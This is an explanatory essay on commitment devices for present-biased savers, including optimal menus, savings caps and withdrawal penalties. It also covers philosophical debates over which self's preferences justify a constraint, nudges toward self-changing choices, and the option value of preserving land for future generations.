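Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked which options a saver should remove if she expects both temptation and new information. She has a budget to divide between consumption now, c, and consumption later, k. Just before dividing it she learns how much she wants to consume now. This *taste shock*, written θ, averages 1 and has nothing to do with the θ that measured dislike of uneven consumption. Her earlier self values the outcome at

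θU(c) + W(k)

and her later self, who makes the choice, values it at

θU(c) + βW(k)

The two selves agree about how the shock θ should affect spending. If the roof leaks, both want to spend more now. They disagree about how much the future should count, and this disagreement is the same whatever the value of θ. The shock need not be a matter of taste in the ordinary sense, since illness or job loss would also make flexibility valuable.

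Only the later self observes θ, and she would exaggerate it if the bank asked, so the saver cannot rely on a contract that fixes c for each value of θ. Instead, the earlier self permits some subset of the combinations of c and k that the budget allows, knowing that the later self will choose her favourite from it. Amador and colleagues exclude insurance, so the saver cannot arrange to receive extra money when θ is high and pay some back when it is low.

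The earlier self should permit every option if there is no temptation, and only one combination if there is no uncertainty about θ. When there is both temptation and uncertainty, it helps to divide the later self's objective by β. This gives (θ/β)U(c) + W(k), which is the earlier self's objective when the taste shock is θ/β. With β = 0.8, a later self whose θ is 1 therefore wants what the earlier self would choose if θ were 1.25, so a single withdrawal does not reveal whether the cause is present bias or a stronger need.

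### An example with two possible tastes

Suppose the budget is 1, U and W are both natural logarithms, and θ is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. The earlier self wants c to be θ/(θ + 1), which is 0.444 when θ is 0.8 and 0.545 when θ is 1.2. If the later self is free to choose, she sets c to θ/(θ + β).

With β = 0.5, the later self chooses c = 0.615 or 0.706, depending on her taste. The earlier self values this at −1.493 on average. (The values are negative because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, and only the differences matter.) If she fixes c at 0.5 in advance, she gets −1.386, an improvement equivalent to a budget about 5 per cent larger. Permitting only her two ideal bundles is slightly worse, at −1.395, because her later self would choose c = 0.545 whatever her taste. No menu that leads the later self to choose differently for the two tastes is better than fixing c, so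 the earlier self should remove all choice.

With β = 0.9, full freedom yields −1.379, which is better than fixing c. A menu with only the two ideal bundles yields −1.376, the best outcome possible. The later self would rather have 0.471 or 0.571, depending on her taste, but neither is available. From the menu, she chooses 0.444 when her taste is low and 0.545 when it is high, so the earlier self gets what she wants in both cases without observing θ.

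Amador and colleagues prove that any two tastes produce the same pattern. When β is no higher than the low taste divided by the high one (here 0.667), the earlier self should permit only one bundle. Above some higher value of β (here about 0.816), she need only offer her two ideal bundles. Between these values, she should still offer two bundles, but they have to differ from her ideals. At β = 0.75, her best menu consists of 0.468 and 0.564, both above her ideals. The larger one must be big enough that a biased later self with the low taste will reject it, and raising the smaller one also helps.

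| β | Full freedom | c fixed at 0.5 | Best cap on c | Best menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.493 | −1.386 | −1.386 | −1.386 (0.5 only) |
| 0.75 | −1.397 | −1.386 | −1.385 | −1.378 (0.468 and 0.564) |
| 0.9 | −1.379 | −1.386 | −1.377 | −1.376 (0.444 and 0.545) |

A cap on consumption now is the same as a minimum level of saving. At β = 0.75 the cap hardly improves on fixing c, because a later self with the low taste can still take her favourite amount, 0.516. The two-bundle menu removes the amounts in the middle, so she chooses 0.468.

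Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected part of the two-taste result. Amador and colleagues had claimed that the earlier self need never offer a bundle that wastes some of the budget, a practice economists call *money burning*. Ambrus and Egorov showed that the best plan can include money burning even with only two tastes. It cannot help in the example above, because with two tastes it is useful only in bundles that leave the saver nothing for later, and a saver with logarithmic utility would never accept such a bundle.

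### Why the strongest tastes share one bundle

With many possible tastes, a simpler rule often works. Let θ be uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5, and let β be 0.8. The later self then behaves like an earlier self whose taste is 1.25 times as strong. If θ is below 1.2, she asks for something the earlier self would approve of under some possible taste, and she "can make a case" for it, as Amador and colleagues put it. If θ is above 1.2, she asks for more than the earlier self would want even with the strongest possible taste, 1.5.

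If the earlier self let these strongest tastes lead to different choices, a later self with a higher θ would have to receive more immediate consumption, although all of them are already taking too much by the earlier self's ranking. She loses nothing by giving them all the same bundle. This is the clearest case for a constraint because it removes choices that she would not approve of under any plausible later taste. If she can imagine a taste that would make her approve of a choice, removing it may leave her worse off, and her disapproval today is not enough to justify removing it.

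The best rule goes somewhat further than this. It sets the cap at the amount the earlier self would choose for the average of the tastes it restricts. In this example it restricts every θ above 1, and these average 1.25, so the cap is 1.25/2.25, or 0.556. The earlier self would want as much as 0.6 for the strongest taste, so the cap removes some amounts she could approve of.

The earlier self removes these options because the later selves who would choose them have tastes that don't justify them. If free to choose, a later self with θ of about 1.1 would take 0.58, but the earlier self would want only 0.525 for that taste. A later self whose taste did justify 0.58 would take about 0.63. Even at θ = 1.5, where the cap is most restrictive, the earlier self slightly prefers the cap to freedom (−1.693 versus −1.697). So it is best to judge an option by the taste of the person who would actually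 choose it, even if some other taste could justify it.

The cap becomes stricter as β falls. It is 0.577 at β = 0.9, where it restricts 27 per cent of possible tastes, 0.536 at β = 0.7, where it restricts 69 per cent, and 0.5 at β = 0.5, where it restricts all of them. With a lower β, the later self overstates her need by more, so the cap has to restrict weaker tastes as well. This lowers the average taste among those it restricts, which in turn lowers the cap. Amador and colleagues prove that the required minimum saving rises as β falls whenever the simple rule is the best one.

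### When a simple minimum is enough

A minimum-savings rule leaves the later self free below the cap. This is the best possible menu if and only if a condition on the distribution of tastes holds. Write F(θ) for the probability that the taste is no higher than θ, and f(θ) for its density, which measures how common tastes near θ are. The condition is that

(1 − β)θf(θ) + F(θ)

must increase with θ, at least up to the weakest taste that the cap restricts. Roughly, tastes must not become rare too abruptly as they get stronger. At β = 0.5 the density may fall by up to about 3 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in θ, and at β = 0.9 by up to about 11 per cent. Every distribution whose density never falls satisfies the condition, including the one in the example, and so does the exponential distribution. When temptation is mild, almost any distribution does.

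The condition comes from what happens when the earlier self removes a small range of amounts from the middle of the menu. Later selves who would have chosen in that range move to one end of it. Those who move down save more, which the earlier self likes, and those who move up save less. If higher tastes quickly become rare within the range, most of the later selves in it are near the bottom and move down, so removing the range is worthwhile. The two-taste example is an extreme case because there are no tastes between 0.8 and 1.2, which is why a cap performed so poorly there at β = 0.75.

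The best constraint also depends on the strongest tastes the saver thinks possible. Amador and colleagues consider the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and in which the probability of a taste above θ falls in proportion to 1/θ^α. The earlier self should remove all choice if α is at least 1/(1 − β) and leave everything open if it is lower, because extreme needs are then common enough that even a very large withdrawal may be justified. At β = 0.8 the threshold is 5, so lowering α from 5.1 to 4.9 changes the best policy from no freedom to complete freedom. This makes it difficult to design a constraint, because extreme needs are rare and their frequency is therefore hard to estimate.

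To choose the right cap, the saver needs to know β and the distribution of tastes. If she is wrong about either, the cap may leave her worse off than having no cap. She could estimate the distribution from people's unrestricted withdrawals, provided she knows β and how they value consumption. This works if tastes differ only in the ranking of options they imply. If some tastes also matter more to her than others, she cannot learn that from withdrawals, which is Sadowski's problem again.

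The same mathematics applies when the two choosers are different people. Amador and colleagues apply it to a parent and a child who values schooling less than the parent does, where the best rule may be a minimum amount of schooling, and to limits on government spending. They also extend it to savers who can resist temptation with effort, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model. Savers with the strongest tastes still receive the same bundle as one another, and a simple minimum is the best rule under somewhat weaker conditions. The minimum can also spare savers the effort of resisting.

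### Penalties and exceptions

The earlier self can attach a financial penalty to an option instead of removing it. *Optimal Illiquidity* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2023) studies households with taste shocks and naive present bias. In its model, the government makes households contribute to accounts that charge a penalty for early withdrawal, then shares the penalties equally among everyone. If all households have the same present-bias factor β, a single account with a penalty of about 1 − β is close to the best system.

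If β = 0.9, a saver who makes a small withdrawal of 1 unit pays a penalty of 0.1 and has 0.9 to spend. Her later self counts only 0.9 of the future value she gives up, and the penalty reduces the present value she gains by the same proportion. She therefore withdraws in the same cases in which her earlier self would have wanted a penalty-free withdrawal. She can still get money to fix a leaking roof, but the penalty will usually deter her from withdrawing it just because she feels like spending. If β differs between households, no single penalty suits everyone, but Beshears and colleagues find that two accounts, one of them completely liquid, come close to the best result.

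Returning the penalties matters to this argument because, if the bank kept or destroyed the money, savers with urgent needs would become poorer when they could least afford it. Ambrus and Egorov nevertheless show in *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties* that a saver may rationally agree in advance to penalties that waste money. They point out that people often withdraw early despite the penalties, and that sudden needs for cash are a major reason. Frequent penalties therefore don't prove that savers chose the wrong account.

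Sometimes the later self can prove her need at a cost. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* adds audits to the problem of choosing which options to permit. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets the later self take anything up to a threshold. If she needs more, she can request an audit and receive what her verified need justifies. The Mindanao bank's exception for a hospital bill is similar, although the bank released the savings without checking how much of them the illness required. When audits are more expensive, it may be better to audit only requests of intermediate size.

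## Whose preferences decide whether a constraint was justified?

Amador and Beshears judged their caps and penalties by the earlier self's ranking. The later self would have chosen differently, so using that ranking needs a defence.

Suppose the saver with β = 0.5, who would otherwise take the 6 at date 1, can lock in the 10 at date 2 for free. The lock leaves her 2 better off by her values at date 0 (5 against 3) and 1 worse off by her values at date 1 (5 against 6). Both valuations are hers, and she makes no mistake about the facts at either date.

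### Strotz on consumer sovereignty

Economists often avoid deciding what is good for people by appealing to *consumer sovereignty*, the principle that each person is the judge of her own good. Strotz thought that this principle has no meaning when a person's ranking of options changes over time. He described the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals", and thought that weighing her interests at different dates is as hard as weighing the interests of different people. He compared her to a family of brothers who live off an estate. The oldest divides the income, and he cares about some brothers more than others. Each year the oldest dies and the next takes over. The current head might put the estate in an irrevocable trust, or favour the brothers he likes while he still can. An outsider who wanted to respect the family's wishes would not know which brother's wishes to follow.

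Strotz nevertheless suggested a practical rule of letting people bind themselves as long as the binding starts only after a couple of years. Writing in the mid-1950s, he supposed that a Mr Smith could weigh the interests of the Mr Smith of 1960 against those of the Mr Smith of 1970 as well as anybody else could. He worried about arrangements that bring immediate pleasure but later harm, such as a man selling himself into bondage.

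The delay helps because the saver's bias at date 0 halves both the 6 and the 10, so it does not change which she prefers. If date 1 is a couple of years away, her lock satisfies the rule. A loan that gave her 6 today and required her to repay 10 next year would violate the rule. She would value it at 6 − 5 = 1 today and accept it, but a year earlier she would have valued it at 3 − 5 = −2.

Strotz restricted his rule to people who know the relevant facts and face no uncertainty. The rule also does little to address changes in values, because a man of twenty may be just as partial to his current ideals when he plans for his fifties as when he plans for tomorrow.

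### The nobleman's promise

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, retells a famous example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, adding names. Pyotr, a young Russian count and socialist, will inherit vast estates when his father dies. He signs a document that will then transfer the land to the peasants who farm it, and that only his wife, Anna, can void. He has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, so he makes Anna promise to refuse if he ever asks her to void it. By the time his father dies, Pyotr has become thoroughly bourgeois, and he asks Anna to void the document.

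Parfit thinks that Anna should refuse. This is puzzling, because the recipient of a promise can normally release the person who made it. Parfit explains that the man now asking is not, in the sense that matters ethically, the man to whom she made the promise. He therefore cannot release her, just as a son cannot release his father from a promise to his mother. For Parfit, what matters is how strongly memories, beliefs, values and the like connect two selves, and this connection can weaken over a lifetime.

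The explanation makes it unclear why the young Pyotr may give the land away, because if the older man is someone else, the land is that man's inheritance. The young man's authority over the estates depends on the two being the same person, which conflicts with Anna's reason to refuse, that they are to some degree different people.

A simpler argument for letting the earlier self decide is that a rational person pursues the aims she has when she chooses. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, attribute this view to the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs. On this view, if she will later want the opposite of what she wants now, she should stop her later self from getting it. One defence of the view is that it makes no sense to pursue goals that one has given up or not yet adopted. Her present preferences may also include some concern for her later ones. A man who expects to want to retire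 and go fishing may already want to save for it, so counting the later preference separately would count it twice. But Strohmaier and Messerli point out that he might instead resent the future fisherman and save less to thwart him.

This view implies coherent advice for each self, but it can't settle whether a constraint was justified, because every self is the present self when she chooses. Under this view, the saver should take the lock at date 0 and break it at date 1 if she can. Anna, or a bank with a customer at the counter, still needs to know which self to obey.

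### Giving every time equal weight

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that a mere difference in time is no reason to care more about one moment of one's life than another. Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that if someone will have a reason to speak Italian when she is in Rome, she has a reason to start learning it now. He thought that someone unmoved by a reason because it lies in the future fails to see herself as persisting through time, with the present as only one time among others.

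This supports the lock. The 6 outweighs the 10 at date 1 only because it is immediate, and without that extra weight the saver would prefer the 10. The economist Frank Ramsey also wanted equal weights for all dates. Strotz objected that equal weighting becomes meaningless when a society has to spread a limited stock over endless generations, but this objection doesn't apply to one person's savings.

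Sidgwick's principle is about when good things happen, so it doesn't help with Pyotr, whose two selves disagree about who should own the land. Treating them equally would mean giving equal weight to each self's valuation of an outcome, and Pettigrew shows that this can lead to unwelcome results. He imagines someone in an oppressive society who can either fight the oppression or adapt by coming to approve of it. Suppose if she fights, she achieves a modest reform, which her past, present and future selves all value at 3. If she adapts, her past and present selves value the unreformed society at 2, but her future self values it at 6. The averages are 3 for fighting and 3.33 for adapting, so with equal weights she should adapt.

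Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection. One reply is to give no weight to future selves whose values are abhorrent. He thinks this does not address milder cases, in which nobody's values are abhorrent but we would still say the person had sold out.

### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew concludes that a person's past, present and future selves may all count, but not necessarily equally. He compares a person to the University of Bristol, which is one institution although its members come and go. The self who is choosing acts for all the selves, like a chief executive. She relies on her own current beliefs about what will happen, but she values each possible outcome by taking a weighted average of the values that all her selves would place on it.

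Pettigrew defends averaging by arguing that a compromise should be no further from the parties than necessary. Suppose someone proposes a compromise between the saver's two selves that values the 10 at 7 and the 6 at 4. Both selves value the 10 at 5, so replacing the 7 with a 5 brings the proposal closer to both. Pettigrew proves that, on a standard measure of distance, every proposal except a weighted average can be moved closer to all the parties at once.

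If the later self has weight w and the earlier self has the rest, the 10 is worth 5 whatever the weights. The 6 is worth

3(1 − w) + 6w = 3 + 3w

The lock is therefore better when w is below two thirds. With equal weights, the lock scores 5 and the alternative scores 4.5, because the earlier self has 2 at stake and the later self has only 1.

Pettigrew thinks rationality places few limits on the weights, but some are more reasonable than others. We may owe weight to a past self whose sacrifices we now benefit from. Following Parfit, he also allows a person to give more weight to selves who share more of her memories and beliefs, and to selves whose values are closer to hers. The saver's two selves differ in little except their view of date 1, so giving either of them much more than half the weight would be hard to defend.

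His example of Fernando is closer to Pyotr's case. Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to give 10 per cent of his pension to effective charities after he retires. He wants to do this now but knows that once retired he will prefer to give the money to his children. Because his older self's values are some distance from his current ones, Fernando can give them less weight and sign. Pettigrew likes that the older self cannot prevail just by wanting the money intensely, because the more intensely he wants it, the further his values are from Fernando's current ones and the less weight they receive.

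### Objections to the weights

In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022), Susanne Burri objects that the theory gives Fernando little guidance. Its strictly rational part requires only that the weights add up to one, so it allows him to sign or not to sign. The advice comes from the further claim that closer values deserve more weight. Burri tests that claim by reversing the case. Fernanda would now like to spend 10 per cent of her pension on quirky portraits, but she knows she will want to give the money to charity when she retires. The argument from closeness implies that she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable to give the older Fernanda more weight because her values are morally better.

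The theory can accommodate this, since Pettigrew doesn't claim to have listed every consideration that bears on the weights. But as Burri says, this also limits the theory's practical help. The details of Fernando's case suggest she is right about what drives our judgement. In the 2018 draft, the older Fernando wants the money for his children. In the published book, he wants portraits of himself and his pets, which makes it much easier to approve of binding him. Many readers probably side with the young Pyotr for the same reason, because they think the peasants should have the land.

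The threshold of two thirds also assumes that both selves' values are on the same scale. The numbers in a utility function have no natural zero or unit, so we could double all the later self's values without changing any of her choices. She would then have as much at stake as the earlier self, and the threshold would fall to one half. We could instead undo the halving at date 0, since the earlier self halves everything she is comparing. Her values would become 10 and 6, so she would have 4 at stake and the threshold would rise to four fifths. We can't tell from the saver's choices which scale is correct.

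Pettigrew proposes to fix the scale by asking a person to compare changes in value. The saver might judge at date 1 that the 10 matters to her as much as it did at date 0. She might also judge that the value of the 6 has risen by as much as the date 0 difference between having it and having nothing. If nothing, the 6 and the 10 were worth 0, 3 and 5 at date 0, then the 6 is now worth 6 and the 10 is still worth 5. Two judgements of this kind fix the zero and the unit, and she doesn't have to sense the absolute strength of any desire.

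She does have to remember how much she used to value things. Strohmaier and Messerli, citing the philosopher Arif Ahmed, doubt that memory is reliable enough. Mothers remember that giving birth hurt but often cannot recall how the pain felt. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest Pettigrew could reply that every decision theory needs somebody to remember what an option was like. This reply seems adequate for the saver, who made her plan recently, but less convincing for Pyotr, who would have to recall how much he cared about the peasants decades ago.

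According to Strohmaier and Messerli, Krister Bykvist questions whether Pettigrew's picture of a person as a collection of selves justifies treating her decision like a group's. In earlier work, Bykvist held that a person's values at different times all matter, so one can reject the comparison with a group without concluding that only the present self's values matter.

Ahmed also objects to Parfit's claim that we may care less about selves to whom we are less connected. If the weights we give those selves shift over time, our preferences can switch, which leaves us open to exploitation. Suppose the saver starts with a right to the 6 at date 1. At date 0 she swaps it for the 10 at date 2. At date 1 she values the 10 at only 5, so she accepts when a trader offers her 5.5 immediately in return for it. She ends up with 5.5 at date 1 instead of the 6 she started with. A sophisticated saver would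 foresee the second trade and refuse the first, but a naive one would not.

Pettigrew replies that being exploitable does not make someone irrational. When a person's beliefs are incoherent, we can use her values to show that other beliefs would serve her better on average. But if her values change, we have no fixed standard for making that judgement. He imagines that in the morning he prefers a ticket to the musical *Hamilton*, and in the afternoon he prefers one to *In the Heights*. Neither preference is the correct standard for judging the other.

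This is a good answer to the claim that the saver must rank the 10 and the 6 the same way at both dates. But she still loses, because at both dates she prefers the original 6 to the 5.5. A constraint that blocked both swaps would benefit both her earlier and later selves, so it is easier to justify than the lock.

### Four criteria from welfare economics

Many economists who study present bias judge policies by a person's *long-run preference*, the ranking she would have if nothing were immediate. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin describe it by imagining an extra date before the first, when she has nothing to decide and gives all later dates equal weight. In the saver's case, this means setting β to 1 and comparing 10 with 6, so the lock is justified. By this standard, she would even be right to accept the locked 8 if it were the only lock available.

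The long-run preference resembles both Strotz's delay and Sidgwick's impartiality, and it has the same limits. Using it as the standard assumes that the extra weight on the present is an error, which the later self may deny. It also can't settle disagreements that arise when preferences change for reasons unrelated to timing, as with Pyotr and his older self, who would still disagree if β were 1.

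Under a more cautious standard, a constraint is justified only if it is an *improvement for every self*, meaning that no self loses and at least one gains. The free lock fails because the later self loses 1, but forbidding the lock also fails because the earlier self would lose 2. The standard is still useful for comparing locks. Both selves prefer the free lock on the 10 to the lock on the 8, so a bank that could offer the first but offers only the second serves them both badly. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider the standard too demanding as a general test, since one self's tiny loss can block a large gain to all the others.

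Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel wanted a test that relies only on choices and makes no claims about selves or true preferences. Under their test of *unambiguous choice*, one option is better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances, including the date. The saver would choose the 10 over the 6 at date 0 and the 6 over the 10 at date 1, so neither is unambiguously better.

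Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. If the saver took the 6 because she had misread the bank's terms, only her choice at date 0 would be left to count, and the lock would be justified. Strong temptation is not enough reason to discard a choice, since someone can give in while knowing exactly what she is giving up.

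Robert Sugden rejects the search for a person's real preferences. Under his *opportunity criterion*, having more options is good for people, whatever they would choose. He has in mind someone who takes responsibility for all her actions, past and future, and doesn't see changing her mind as a failing. Losing the 6 is a loss for her that no forecast of her preferences can make up for, because the lock blocks her choice if she will want the 6 and is unnecessary if she won't.

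The criterion is harder to apply to a lock that she is free to refuse, because offering it gives her one more option at date 0 and accepting it leaves her with fewer at date 1. The criterion does rule out imposing the lock on her on the basis of what she is expected to want. This protects people from officials who think they know better, but it ignores the fact that an extra option can make someone worse off. In Gul and Pesendorfer's example, the woman who wanted a vegetarian lunch was better off, even by her own account, without the hamburger on the menu.

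| Standard | Is the free lock on the 10 justified? |
|---|---|
| Present self | Yes at date 0, no at date 1 |
| Equal concern for all dates | Yes, since 10 is more than 6 |
| Weighted average | Yes, if the later self's weight is below two thirds |
| Long-run preference | Yes, since 10 is more than 6 |
| Improvement for every self | No verdict, since one self gains 2 and the other loses 1 |
| Unambiguous choice | No verdict, since her choice depends on the date |
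| Opportunity | Not on the basis of any expected preference |

When a criterion gives no verdict on a lock, that matters more if someone else imposes the lock than if the saver requests it. If she requests it, the bank can at least point to her consent at date 0. A government that locks up her money without asking has only the prediction that she would otherwise take the 6. That prediction is enough under only one of these four criteria from welfare economics, the long-run preference, and a government that relies on that criterion needs to be confident that her later self's choice comes from present bias.

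### Approval that the constraint produces

All these standards are easier to apply when the constraint doesn't change the later self's values. The saver wants the 6 at date 1 whether or not she can have it, but Strotz's recruit may approve of enlisting only because the army changed his values.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called decisions that change the chooser in this way "big decisions". Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate them with Anne, who currently prefers travelling to having a child but expects that preference to reverse if she becomes a mother. Ullmann-Margalit advises consulting *higher-order preferences*, which are preferences about what to prefer. Anne should ask whether she would like to become a person who prefers settling down. Strohmaier and Messerli object that motherhood may change her higher-order preferences too, in which case the same problem arises for them.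 They also doubt that such preferences always deserve priority, since Anne might want to be someone who enjoys family life and then be miserable living it.

Ullmann-Margalit also suggested taking small steps, as when a couple live together before they marry. This is sensible advice for anyone designing a constraint, because a trial period lets people judge the arrangement before it has fully changed them. The advice doesn't help Anne much, because she can't have a child on a trial basis.

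The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that such choices are harder still because the chooser can't know beforehand what the new life will be like. In her view, someone without children cannot imagine being a parent well enough to assign it a value, and statistics about other parents are too coarse to supply one. Her solution is to ask whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. Strohmaier and Messerli find this unsatisfactory because Paul also thinks that an authentic choice requires imagining the outcome, and a person can want to discover an outcome without imagining it.

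Pettigrew is more willing to rely on other people's testimony. If 40 per cent of comparable parents value parenthood at 2 and 60 per cent at 4, Anne can use the average of 3.2. Not knowing what having a child is like may sometimes make no difference to the decision. Kevin Reuter and Messerli consider someone whose decision depends 40 per cent on her partner's wishes, 35 per cent on money and 25 per cent on that experience. If her partner wants a child and money favours neither option, having a child scores 0.575 before she considers the experience. Remaining childless scores at most 0.425, even if the experience counts entirely against having a child.

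But even if Anne could predict perfectly that she would approve, that might not justify steering her towards the choice. This question has come up in the debate about *nudges*, which are ways of presenting a choice that make one option more likely to be chosen, such as listing the healthy dishes first in a cafeteria. A nudge is milder than a constraint because it doesn't remove any option or make any much costlier. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it influences would judge themselves better off for it. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) discusses a worry that Paul and Sunstein raise about this test. Suppose a government nudges a man who prefers to stay childless into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test, but he is glad only because the nudge changed what he values.

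Pettigrew shows that requiring a person's approval both before and after a nudge is still too weak a test. Suppose a woman without children values her present life at 120 and parenthood at 128. If she becomes a parent, she will value parenthood at only 12 and the childless life at 8. She prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge toward parenthood passes the test, even though it takes her from a life she values at 120 to one she will value at 12.

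When a person is glad of a choice, she compares two outcomes using only the values that the choice gave her. Pettigrew argues that we should instead compare how much she would value each life if she were living it. He imagines two meals, each served with a pill that changes the diner's tastes. The first pill makes her love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and she gets the sorbet. The second makes her hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, and she gets the ice cream. She will be glad she got her dessert rather than the other only if she takes the second meal, yet the first is plainly better.

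Sometimes a person would be glad whichever option she took. Elizabeth Harman has examined cases like that of Deborah, who has a virus and can try for a baby now or in three months. A child conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, while a child conceived later would face no such risk. Deborah would love either child and be glad she had that one, so she cannot use her future gladness to decide when to conceive. Pettigrew points out that her present preference for waiting breaks the tie.

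Pettigrew also tests for approval before and after the choice, but uses a weighted average of the values that the person's selves assign to each option. If the woman gives her present self a weight of three quarters before the choice, parenthood is worth 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99 to her and the childless life 120, so the nudge is not legitimate.

The test does less well with the man who was happy to have adopted. Before the nudge he values his childless life at 12 and parenthood at 8, and as a parent he will value parenthood at 128. With the same weights, parenthood is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38 before he adopts. It also comes out ahead afterwards, so the nudge is legitimate under the test. Yet this is the kind of nudge that made Thaler and Sunstein's test look wrong. The result before adoption hardly depends on the weights, since parenthood beats 12 as long as the future self has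 a weight above one thirtieth. The nudge itself creates almost all the value that favours it, which is the Stoic objection again. Pettigrew allows, but does not require, the man to give very little weight to a future self he finds alien.

The saver's approval is better evidence than the recruit's that the constraint was justified. If she accepts the lock, she will probably be glad at date 2 that she did, when she has the 10. She already favoured the lock at date 0, and it hasn't changed how she values money. The recruit's approval is even weaker evidence that he was right to enlist if he was reluctant beforehand and would have been just as content staying at home.

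Many people have never decided how much weight to give their future selves. Pettigrew thinks a government may nudge them only if it has strong evidence that they would choose weights that support the nudge. Otherwise it would be shaping its citizens' aims, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. He bases this limit on the danger of letting a body with so much power decide what people will come to want. He doesn't base it on autonomy, because on one common account people are autonomous if they endorse their aims after reflecting on them and on how they acquired them. The man who adopted would endorse his new aims, so that account wouldn't protect him.

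## Should options be kept open for future generations whose preferences are unknown?

Unlike the saver who agreed to her lock and the recruit who signed up, people who are not yet born cannot agree to a decision such as clearing a forest. They also cannot hold the present generation to account. The chapter *Green Economics and Sustainability* objects that future voters cannot remove today's politicians from office. The present generation can't safely guess future people's wishes from its own either. Norton, Costanza and Bishop (1998) accept that economists can treat tastes as fixed in the short term, but argue that this makes no sense over the long periods that matter for sustainability.

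The present generation can limit its own options to protect those of future generations, for example by banning logging in an old forest. It can also limit future generations' options, either by felling the forest or by making it a reserve that nobody may ever open.

### Preserving now and deciding later

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and two papers by the economist Claude Henry from the same year showed that ignorance of later values can itself be a reason to leave options open. Arrow and Fisher's example is a redwood forest that the authorities could keep for recreation or open to loggers. Sunstein retells it in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008).

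Suppose a piece of land yields 6 units of benefit now and 6 later if the present generation develops it. If the present generation preserves it, it yields 4 now, and later its natural state will be worth either 12 or 0, with equal chance, depending on what people then want. Those people could still develop the land and get 6 units, but nobody can undo development.

| Plan | Now | Later, if people value the land at 12 | Later, if they value it at 0 | Average total |
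|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Preserve for ever | 4 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| Preserve, then decide | 4 | 12 | 6 | 13 |

The third plan is better than the first two because the later generation will keep the land if it values it at 12 and develop it otherwise. Kreps's diner gained in the same way from a menu with both fish and steak, but here one generation preserves the options and another chooses between them. An analyst who compared only the first two plans would recommend development.

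Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines *quasi-option value* as the gain from learning before the later choice, if the land has been preserved until then. Preserving the land for now is worth 13 with learning. Without learning, it is worth 10, because the later choice would be between keeping land worth 6 on average and developing it for 6. The quasi-option value is therefore 3. Developing at once is worth 12, only 2 more than preserving for ever, so it is better to wait. The definition preferred in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, compares waiting with the best immediate commitment and so gives 13 − 12 = 1. Both definitions lead to the same decision, but anyone reading an estimate needs to know which one the analyst used.

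The argument does not rely on an aversion to risk, since it compares simple averages. It does rely on three features of the example:

- Someone has to learn what the land is worth before the later decision. If the chance of finding out is r, waiting yields 10 + 3r, so it beats development only if r is above two thirds.
- The possible values have to be far enough apart. If the land will be worth 9 or 3 instead of 12 or 0, the average is still 6, but waiting yields only 11.5.
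- Development has to be hard to undo. If people could restore the land for a cost of less than 4, it would be better to develop it now and restore it if they turned out to want it.

Unknown preferences meet the first condition more easily than unknown facts do. Biologists may never find out everything a forest contains, but a later generation will presumably know what it wants, even if it doesn't know what the next one will want. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, apply the argument to pollution. If we control pollution and then learn that later generations care little about the lake, we can start polluting again, but if we pollute first and then learn that they care a great deal, it may be too late. Fisher and Hanemann assume that we will get this information whatever we do, through the passage of time or separate research. If people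 could learn the value of developed land only by developing some of it, that would be a reason to develop at least a small part.

### Who pays for the option

A saver who keeps her options open makes a sacrifice for her own later benefit, but in the land example the present generation makes the sacrifice for a later one. If the land is left undeveloped, the present generation gets 4 instead of 6, and the later generation gets either 12 or 6 instead of a certain 6. The present generation loses 2 so that the later one can gain 3 on average. The later generation cannot lose, because it can always develop the land.

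The extra unit in the total therefore doesn't settle whether the present generation should make the sacrifice. If it gives the later generation's benefits a weight of w relative to its own, waiting is worth 4 + 9w and developing is worth 6 + 6w, so waiting is better only if w is above two thirds. Governments commonly discount later benefits by a few per cent a year. At 3 per cent, the weight falls below two thirds after 14 years, less than a generation.

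Summers and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Policymaking for posterity*, doubt that people would accept discounting the welfare of distant generations if they thought about it directly. They imagine two comets and a missile that can deflect only one. Comet A has a 1 per cent chance of destroying all sentient life in 100 years, and comet B has a 10 per cent chance of doing so in 400 years. Summers and Zeckhauser would aim at comet B and suspect that most readers would too. Yet at a discount rate of even 1 per cent, the extra 300 years reduce the weight on B's victims to about a twentieth of the weight on A's, so a policymaker who discounted at that rate would aim at comet A. The example is good evidence that many people don't care much less about a generation just because it is further in the future. It doesn't show how much they would give up for that generation, because the missile costs the same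 whichever comet they choose.

### When uncertainty about tastes changes nothing

Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, examined the case for caution using a resource such as oil, which people value only for what they get by using it up. At some later date, the satisfaction from any amount of oil will change. With probability q it rises by a fraction a, and otherwise it falls by a fraction b. The planner maximises average satisfaction over all generations, so only one number matters:

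Γ = q(1 + a) + (1 − q)(1 − b)

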